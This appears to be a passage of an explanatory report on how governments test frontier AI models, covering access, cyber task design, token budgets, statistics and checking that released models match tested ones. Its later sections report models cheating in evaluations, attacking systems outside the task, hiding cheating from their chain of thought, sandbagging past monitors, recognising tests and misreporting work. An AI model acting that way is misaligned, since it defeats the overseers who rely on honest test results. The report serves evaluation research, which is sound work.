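For today's frontier models, the proven options are therefore visits to the developer's offices and interfaces that let testers query the model, use versions with fewer safeguards and read chains of thought. Developers have previously offered further training and token probabilities through interfaces, so Charnock and colleagues think Access Level 2 is already feasible. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and four months later Apollo Research was still asking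 for white-box access. Developers could probably build the interfaces, but they have had little reason to do so for outsiders.

### Choosing for two models

Suppose a developer brings a government two models in the same month. One is a faster version of a model already on sale. The other is new, and in the developer's own tests it completed twice as many hacking tasks as any earlier model.

For the faster version, Access Level 1 should be enough. Officials need the customer version, the helpful-only version, the chain of thought and a list of what changed so that they can repeat their earlier tests. Suppose the old model captured 20 of 50 flags and the update captures 23. If the two runs are independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about ten, so a score of 23 is no cause for alarm, though 35 would be. Officials should decide beforehand which result would trigger a deeper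 test, because the developer may sincerely but wrongly believe that an update is minor. Since automated tests take only a week or two, officials may not need all 20 business days.

Testers should have Access Level 2 to the new model from the start. They should be able to train it further on hacking tasks, see token probabilities and read the company's test methods and results, and they should have at least 20 business days. If the model does suspiciously badly, or if the decision to release it depends on the outcome, they should also examine its activations, either through an interface or at the company's offices. None of this requires a copy of the weights. But if a test uses classified questions that the developer must not see, officials would need either isolated machines at the company that only they control or a copy of the weights in a government facility, until enclaves can hold a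 model of that size.

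## How is a government evaluation carried out?

AISI has published much of the method behind its cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. This evaluation is therefore a useful example of the process, from choosing a threat to writing the final report.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

Testers start by working out who might use a model to cause harm, what the attacker wants, and which missing skill the model could supply. Suppose a criminal gang has entered a company's network with a stolen password and wants to take over all of it. The gang has to find the other computers, steal more passwords and exploit flaws, one step after another, so the test should measure whether the model can do those things. If the worry is about beginners, the AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems.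 An expert's prompts might get help that a beginner would not think to ask for.

Next, the testers have to say exactly what they are measuring. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes Britain, the United States and the EU, asks testers to do this in advance and to state what they leave out. "Hacking ability" is too vague, so AISI chose something it could count, the steps needed to take over a simulated company network it built, called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

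The simulation is easier to attack than many real networks because nobody defends it and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a success is evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks, but doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended one. Biology tests differ more from the real threat, because testers can't ask anyone to make a dangerous virus. They have to use harmless tasks instead, and get evidence from specialists that these tasks need similar skills.

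### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The model answers hundreds of questions on, say, laboratory methods, and a second model marks the open-ended answers against a list of points written by experts. Testers check the second model by comparing some of its marks with human marks. A question set can cover a whole field in days. It tests the model's knowledge, but not whether a person could use the answers. The AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

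Agent tasks test what a model can do with tools. A capture-the-flag task usually isolates one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. A simulated network tests whether the model can combine many skills and recover from its mistakes. A model could do well on the separate tasks and still fail partway through a simulated network, so AISI uses both.

Testers need a controlled trial to find out whether a model makes people more dangerous. They give some beginners the model and others only existing tools, such as internet search, and compare how well the two groups do on a harmless task. Random assignment prevents the more skilled people from choosing the model. Suppose 15 of 30 people succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it. The difference is 30 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 53 points. The model probably helped, but the trial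 can't show whether it helped a little or a lot. These trials are also slow, so no government can run one for every danger.

Specialists attack a model's safeguards by trying to get it to help with something it should refuse. They may work through the known steps of a crime or start from a broad goal and see how far they get. If they succeed, the safeguards can fail, but an unsuccessful attempt doesn't prove the safeguards are secure, because other people or more time might get a different result. Experts usually try each scenario only once because their time is expensive.

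AISI plans to run quick automated tests first and bring in specialists and human trials if the results are worrying. This saves time, but a dangerous model that scores low on the quick tests might never be tested thoroughly. AISI acknowledges that it doesn't know how often this would happen.

### Before the model arrives

Testers keep their tasks secret so that no developer can train a model on them. In 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for mistakes.

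AISI writes down its methods before it receives a model, a practice scientists call preregistration. The plan covers the kind of headline claims the report might make, but testers decide the final prompts and tool settings later because they have to fit them to the model.

This fitting can inflate a score in the same way as publishing the best of ten runs. The international network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the reported score. Testers shouldn't look at the last set until they finish tuning. With 50 tasks, only 10 to 15 would be left for the reported score, and each would move it by 7 to 10 points. To report on 50 tasks, a government following these proportions would have to write about 170 to 250. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with few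 tasks would do better to use a smaller share for tuning.

### Running the test in Inspect

AISI runs its tests in Inspect, a software framework that it made free for anyone to use in 2024. For a capture-the-flag task, a run goes roughly like this:

1. Inspect sends the model the instructions and a list of the tools it can use.
2. The model writes a command, and Inspect runs it inside the practice system and returns the output.
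3. The model reads the output and tries something else, until it submits a flag or reaches a limit.
4. Inspect compares the flag with the correct one and records the score.
5. It saves a transcript of everything the model wrote and did, along with the settings.

Testers can run the same task repeatedly on models from different developers. CAISI also uses Inspect, according to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, so the British and American institutes can exchange tests more easily. AISI reported in June that more than 240 people had contributed to the software. Because the code is public, a developer that disputes a result can check how the framework works without seeing the secret tasks.

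The testers then use the tuning tasks to find how to get the model's best performance. They might find that it misunderstood an instruction, or that it does better when allowed to reason for longer. The international network asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. It also says testers should always mark different models by the same rules, but need not always give them the same prompt. When the aim is to measure each model's best performance, using a prompt that suits only one model would be unfair to the others.

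AISI also tries to match the attacker's situation. In a cyber test in July 2026, AISI gave the agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters to measure the agents' underlying ability. This made the test more realistic but also riskier to run.

### How the budget changes the score

An agent uses tokens as it reads, reasons and writes commands. Testers limit the number of tokens so that a stuck agent doesn't run forever. But long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, and the score understates the model's ability.

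The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can have a very large effect on the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. The best models in mid-2026 managed tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a government that had stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could take over the network.

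The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI found that the trend in task length over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A government that kept the old limit of 2.5 million to make its results comparable from year to year would have underestimated the improvement.

Larger budgets need not be very expensive. In a study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Further gains quickly become more expensive, because each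 doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

Time limits can have the same effect as token limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench, a set of software tasks, let models use up to about 7.3 million tokens. If a developer's server ran at half speed, the same time limit would allow about half as many.

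Extra attempts help most when the model learns whether it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five sets of tasks, allowing up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, extra attempts raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they weren't. More tokens didn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added about 0.3 points.

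The scoring behind these figures was lenient, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This is often reasonable for hacking, since an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might wait weeks to find out that it was wrong, and could make far fewer attempts. The number of attempts allowed should therefore depend on the threat, and the report should show how the score changes with that number. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

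### Running the test repeatedly

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of its 32 steps. AISI could truthfully have reported that the model could take over the network, that it did so in 30% of attempts, or that it completed about 69% of the steps on average.

Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do the task, but too few to show how reliably. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it. The newer version may well be better, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

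If the model never succeeds, there is a simple way to work out how high its success rate could still be. Let *p* be the chance of success in one run. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the runs are independent. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This overestimates *p* when there are few runs, so the table uses the exact equation.

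| Runs without a success | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row matters because AISI often runs each cyber task five times. A model that fails a task five times in a row could still have a success rate of almost half. Even after 100 failures in a row, the rate could be 3%, and an attacker making 1,000 attempts at that rate would average 30 successes. The same formula applies to safeguards if *p* is the chance that the model gives dangerous help.

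This works only if the runs are independent. Suppose a tester runs each of 20 prompts five times and gets 100 safe answers. If the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer to the same prompt, those 100 answers provide little more information than 20 would, and the limit for other prompts of that kind is about 14%, not 3%.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

One genuine success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure has many possible explanations. The budget may have been too small, the tools may have been broken, the testers may have been unlucky, or the model may have refused or held back.

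AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, involves attacking industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so the result showed little about how well the model could attack the equipment. The newer version later completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

Testers can make a failure more informative by ruling out explanations other than a lack of ability. They can run the task many times, raise the budget until the score stops improving, and check that a person can complete the task with the same tools. They can also give credit for partial progress. A model that always fails at step 3 of 32 is probably much further from taking over the network than one that fails at step 31, though both score zero if only a complete takeover counts. After these checks, officials may reasonably conclude that the model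 is unlikely to succeed with the methods the testers tried, though someone might find a better method soon afterwards.

### When to stop

A fixed plan, such as 200 questions asked ten times each, can waste runs on results that are already clear. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool that works with Inspect and can stop a test early. As AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains, the tool repeatedly estimates the model's success rate and the range in which the true rate probably lies. It stops the test when that range is narrow enough, such as five percentage points wide, or when more runs barely narrow it. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

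Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because the next run might have produced the first success. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of five points requires a range no more than one point wide.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned runs. Pilditch completed all the runs and checked where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

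These savings came from public tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, with about 200 questions each. A cyber test with five runs per task has far fewer runs to save. The weakest model in the nine settings succeeded about 5% of the time, so the rule for rare successes never applied there. Pilditch tested that rule separately, and in one of his simulations, ranges that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. For a rare but very serious danger, a government would be wise to set a minimum number of runs using the 3/*n* rule, and let the tool stop the test only after those runs are complete.

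### Comparing the model with people

Testers need to know how people do on the same questions to interpret a model's score. AISI reports that experts with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. A model that scored 45% on both sets would have beaten the biology experts and come close to the chemistry experts.

A comparison between a model and people depends on who the people are and the conditions they work under. Experts who have internet access, plenty of time and a bonus for right answers will set a higher standard than unpaid volunteers in a hurry. The people chosen should also fit the threat. If officials fear that a model will make beginners dangerous, they need to know how beginners perform without it. For long tasks, testers may have to estimate how long a person would need, as AISI did with its figure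 of 20 hours for The Last Ones.

### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can use the transcripts to check whether a score reflects the model's ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI found refusals and faulty tool use when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its earlier agent tests. Such runs count as failures in the total, but they are weak evidence about the model's ability.

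Successes need checking too, because models cheat. In AISI's cyber tests, they searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task. An automated monitor checked 475 runs from each of five models and caught such attempts in 7.8% to 14.1% of them, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. When a setup error by AISI made one task impossible to solve, a model tried to get into the institute's own testing systems instead.

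Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their chain of thought. AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes a result. It knows of no successful cheating in its published scores. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models to search them.

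Testers should decide in advance how to count cheating, since that choice alone changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from about 11 hours to more than 270. Closing the loophole that allowed the cheating and rerunning the affected tasks is better, where possible.

### Reporting the uncertainty

If a model captures 30 of 50 flags without cheating, its score is 60%. But if the 50 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from about 45% to 74%. Running the same 50 tasks 100 times would give a very precise score for those tasks, but would reduce the uncertainty about its performance on others much less. NIST analysed 22 AI models on three well-known tests using statistical models that separate these sources of uncertainty and estimate how hard each question is.

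The international network recommends keeping the full transcripts and recording the version of the model, the company running it, the version of the test code and all the settings. For an agent test, a useful report would also give the token limit, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and how the testers dealt with cheating. Without these details, another government couldn't tell whether a different score came from a different model or a different test.

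### The joint exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine of the network's ten members, all except the United States, tested AI agents together. Britain led the part on cyber security, and Singapore the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The main aim was to learn how to test agents, so the report doesn't name the models.

Singapore's part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so nobody could lose real money or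 data.

The members tested two models as agents. The larger, a closed model, passed 33–57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, an open-weight model, passed 14–35%. Two other models also marked the runs, and people checked their work. The better judge disagreed with the people on 15–36% of tasks, and the other on 23–41%. Both tended to be too lenient, although in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter than the people.

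The larger model did better in every language, but this doesn't show that it was twice as safe. In some tasks, an agent that couldn't use the tools got the same "fail" as one that did something harmful. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent that was merely bad at using tools could therefore look dangerous, and a later model could look safer just because it used them better.

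Comparing languages was even harder. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. People also disagreed about what counted as harmful, for example whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Each model did each task only once in the main test. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, a score of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, before counting any mistakes in translation or marking. Most small differences between languages are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

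South Korea tested one possible cause of variation, the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. It ran the larger model five times at each of 11 temperatures and found no significant difference in the pass rate. France rewrote the instructions for the judges, which had asked them to identify each task's type even though the organisers already knew it.

Sharing the tasks and software was therefore not enough to make the results comparable. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the doubtful cases before testing, having people check translated tools, and trying out the judges' instructions in advance. Scoring safety and skill separately and running each task several times would also help. With these steps, if Britain and Japan got different results for the same model, they would have a better chance of finding out why.

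## How can testers know that the result reflects the released model?

Suppose a government reports in June that a new model captured only 5 of 50 flags, and in September criminals use the released model to break into a hospital's network. The officials may have run their test properly and still misjudged the model, for one of three reasons:

1. The company changed the model, or the software around it, after the test.
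2. The testers failed to draw out the model's full ability.
3. The model recognised the test and behaved differently from how it behaves with customers.

Testers need very different methods to check that the company released the model it submitted and that the model performed as well as it could during testing. Comparing the submitted and released files can confirm only the first.

### Changes after the test

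Outside testers usually get a model before the developer has finished it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's testing of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, a copy of the weights saved at one point in development. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Training after the test can change a model a good deal. Ticong reports that in an Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. That update made the model safer, but another could make it less safe, and in either case findings about the old version would be a poor guide to the new one.

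The product may change even if the weights stay the same, because the developer also adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question), chooses settings such as how long the model may reason, and puts filters around the model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that these two products are the same model, except that Fable has classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. AISI runs its cyber tests with filters off, so the results don't describe what an ordinary Fable customer would get.

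The same model name can also refer to more than one version. OpenAI warns that the scores it lists for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Two customers may get different answers even from the same weights, because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as high risk.

### Checking that the model is the same

The most exact check is to compare cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The developer can calculate the hash in front of the testers in June and again on its servers in September. If the two hashes match, the stored weights are identical, and the government has confirmed this without taking a copy.

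But a matching hash doesn't prove that the servers use that file to answer customers, and it doesn't cover the system prompt or filters unless the developer fingerprints those too. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because developers often convert weights to a less precise number format to run a model more cheaply, and this harmless conversion changes the hash completely.

Attested hardware can show testers which weights file produced the answers in a session, provided that the chip and its maker are trustworthy. The secure enclaves used in Google's double-blind pilot sign a fingerprint of the software they are running, and that software can check the hash of the weights before loading them. A company could still run a different model for its customers on machines without attestation. To rule this out, it would have to provide the same proof for the machines that serve customers.

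*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to check the public service. An auditor sends random queries as a normal user and uses verifiable computation, a mathematical method of confirming that a server ran the promised calculation. The scheme assumes that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of queries. If every check worked perfectly, 30 queries would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the company cheated on one query in 1,000, the same 30 queries would catch it only 3% of the time. The scheme also assumes that the company cheats to save money. A government may instead worry that customers are getting a more capable and more expensive model than the one it tested.

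Officials can also buy ordinary accounts after release and repeat some of their tests, as GAO did without telling the developers. The results show how the product behaved for those accounts on those days. A lower score is ambiguous, because filters may be hiding an ability the model still has. Officials can narrow down the cause by adding harmless tasks of similar difficulty to the hacking tests. If the model does worse only on the hacking tests, filters or refusals are the likely cause. If it does worse on both, the developer has probably changed the model or its settings. Officials should use several accounts, since the developer may treat an account that asks only about hacking as high-risk.

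### Comparing the answers

Statistical tests can compare two interfaces using only their answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, testing whether answers from a known model and answers from the service under examination could have come from the same source. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) describes a version of this test.

Both interfaces continue the same prompts. The similarity of two answers, *k*, is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If *P* stands for answers from the known model and *Q* for answers from the service, the tester calculates

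*D* = average *k*(*P*, *P*) + average *k*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2 × average *k*(*P*, *Q*)

Suppose two answers from the known model agree at 4 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 4, and an answer from one agrees with an answer from the other at 3. Then *D* is 4 + 4 − (2 × 3) = 2. If the service were running the known model, all three averages would be about 4 and *D* would be close to zero. To check whether a *D* of 2 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two piles, recalculates *D*, and repeats this many times. If the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the two interfaces differ.

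*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues used this approach and found that a third of the audited services offering Meta's open Llama models deviated from the published weights. But a service can easily defeat the test by sending only some requests to the substitute. If it sends 10%, *D* in the example falls from 2 to 0.02, because *D* shrinks with the square of that share. The test is also poor at detecting less precise copies of the same weights. Cai and colleagues found that for smaller models it usually detected such copies about 5% of the time, no more often than it would falsely flag an honest service.

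Newer tests look for more distinctive traits. When asked for a random number, models pick some numbers more often than others, so *One Token Is Enough* identifies them from one-token answers. Another method uses the wrong answers that a model repeatedly gives at the edge of its knowledge. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises most of these tests for using only one configuration of the claimed model as a reference. They can therefore wrongly flag an honest company that changes its system prompt, or mistake a derived model for the original. The second mistake is worse for a government, because training a model further after the government has tested it produces such a derivative.

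*API-TAIL* (2026) allows for honest changes in settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words, but the auditor needs the model's weights, which a government testing a closed model rarely has. The government could instead save a few thousand answers to harmless questions during the pre-release test and compare them with the public service's answers later. A clear difference would be good reason to ask the developer what had changed. A match would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because training aimed at one dangerous skill might leave the answers to harmless questions almost untouched. Goyal, Cen and Ho's experiment with manipulated answers showed that more queries don't help if the outputs contain too little evidence.

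### Abilities the testers missed

Even when testers have the right model, they may underestimate it by stopping it too early. AISI found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two sets of software tasks by about 25%.

AISI's data also give a rough way to tell whether a token budget was reasonable. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. If a model fails at a week-long task with 10 million tokens, the failure is therefore almost no evidence of what it can do. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether more tokens still let a model do harder tasks. The relationship between working time and tokens varies a good deal from task to task, and AISI has established it only for hacking and software.

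Testers can't assume that a new model has every ability its predecessor had. Newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. A government that ran only a few tasks could happen to pick these and conclude that the new model was weaker.

Further training can recover abilities that prompting doesn't reach, as it did for the small biology model whose hazardous knowledge had seemed gone. In October 2026 AISI reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for open models that work with proteins, but that it might not last if someone trained the model further. Testing such a model as published could therefore underestimate what a user could do with it after more training.

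### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but AI models have become good at recognising tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It can make a model look safer than it is, if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being watched, or more dangerous, if it behaves badly because it treats a simulation as unreal and therefore harmless.

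*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it seemed to serve a practical purpose. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 0.5 would mean guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

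Those figures probably overstate how often a model notices a test on its own, because the researchers asked it to look for one. Small differences between models also mean little, because transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, and this sort of bias was large enough to change the ranking.

AISI counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. In Souly and colleagues' study, Claude models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. The Opus 4.5 snapshot made such remarks in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The rates are higher in some newer models. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest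 setting. AISI and Apollo used different tests, so their results don't show that Astra is more suspicious than Sonnet 4.5.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results depended on what the model thought the test was for. When it guessed correctly, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it respected the warning only 22.8% of the time, presumably because the warning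 then looked like a trick.

Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment to test whether this correlation was causal. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted the results strongly in opposite directions. The match between test and real situations was only approximate, and OpenAI was studying its own models. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that a model always behaves better when it knows it is being tested.

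The newest models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice took an environment that tempted models to cheat and added a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work, tested only this environment, and called the work very tentative.

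### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is harder to study than cheating, because a model that hides an ability looks much like one that lacks it. AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI dealt with this by training models to sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The team also prepared three honest models with odd but harmless habits, and a second team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how any of the models had been trained.

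After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals, the second team had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing all five.

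Training on a single correct example of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. It is still useful to governments because they mainly need to know what a model can do, and they can learn that without establishing whether the earlier low score was deliberate.

This remedy requires a correct solution to the kind of task on which the model is holding back, because examples from a different kind of task didn't work. For some of the worst dangers, nobody can safely write such a solution. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than ones that underperform to pursue a goal of their own.

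There is little sign that models have sandbagged in real government tests. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI searched its past test runs and found no evidence of sandbagging, though it did find some awareness of testing. The search was for overt signs, which a skilful sandbagger might not leave. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without being caught, the model could do so even against monitors built to detect sandbagging. This does not show that Astra would sandbag uninstructed.

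### Four responses and where they fail

The most direct response is to make tests more realistic. AISI adapted Petri, an open-source tool in which another AI model simulates the user and the output of software tools, to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It then compared the results with records of its staff's everyday use of Claude Code. On ordinary tasks, the model that was best at telling the two apart identified the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

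The sabotage tasks were still recognizable as tests because the situations were more sensitive than anything in the everyday records. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable. They also argue that it might not matter much, since a model that suspects such a task in a test would probably be just as suspicious of a real one. That is plausible for a model's first reaction, but in a real deployment the model has much longer to work out that the stakes are genuine.

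Realistic tests can uncover behaviour that cruder tests miss. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a harmful request that looked legitimate in 19 transcripts when the tests were more realistic, up from 4. Opus 4.8 misreported its work on long tasks in 14 transcripts, up from 5. Not all of the increase came from the models being less suspicious, because the realistic tests also worded the requests less bluntly.

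Any such advantage may be short-lived. OpenAI acknowledged in a recent post that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, Infobae reports. A tester's own computers can also leak clues. When AISI put an agent in a sealed area of its research platform, the agent worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity.

Testers can also read the chain of thought, and discount or repeat runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test. This misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down, which Anthropic found in both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. AISI recorded no mentions of testing from GPT-5, but it couldn't see that model's reasoning, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 didn't suspect a test. Newer models can also control what they write in their chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning,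 such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

Internal probes measure a model's internal activity, so they don't rely on what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that all of them distinguished tests from real use somewhere in that activity. Researchers can also alter the activity. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. But an adjustment could also affect something else the tester wants to measure. In AISI's sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but falsely flagged honest models. Probes also require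 white-box access, which governments rarely have for closed models.

The last response is to compare tests with real use. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue each one, with another AI model simulating the tools. A third model, asked to pick the original from two continuations, chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from a mixture of models.

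A government can't easily do this itself, because the developer holds the records and they contain private conversations. Everyday records also reveal little about rare dangers. Records of thousands of ordinary programming tasks might show how often an agent deletes files without asking, but probably not whether it would help someone build a weapon.

### What a government can say when it finds nothing

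No test can certify that a capability is absent, because a model that fails a thousand times might still succeed with a better prompt or a larger budget, or might have been holding back. Evaluators sometimes decline to draw even a weaker conclusion. Apollo thought that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence either way, because Astra was aware of being tested and Apollo had three days for the work. In another case, an outside evaluator wouldn't issue any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

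A negative result should reassure officials more if the test was likely to detect the ability in a model that had it. Suppose officials think before testing that there is a 20% chance a model can take over a company's network. If their test would detect that ability 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm, a negative result lowers the chance to 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5%. If the test would detect it only 30% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance only to 0.14 ÷ 0.94, or about 15%.

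Governments could estimate that detection rate by giving their testers models with known hidden abilities, as AISI did. AISI's practice and final games included a total of ten models and one team, which were too few to produce a reliable figure. If the true rate were about 80%, testers would need roughly 60 models to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. Even then, the figure might not apply to a model that had learned to hide its abilities differently from the test models.

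A government can strengthen its case by testing easier tasks that the dangerous one depends on. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Testers might argue, for example, that taking over a network requires finding flaws in programs, and that the model can't do it because it can't find even simple flaws after further training and with a generous budget. The argument fails if the model can get into the network another way, such as by tricking an employee into revealing a password, or if it was holding back on the easy tasks too.

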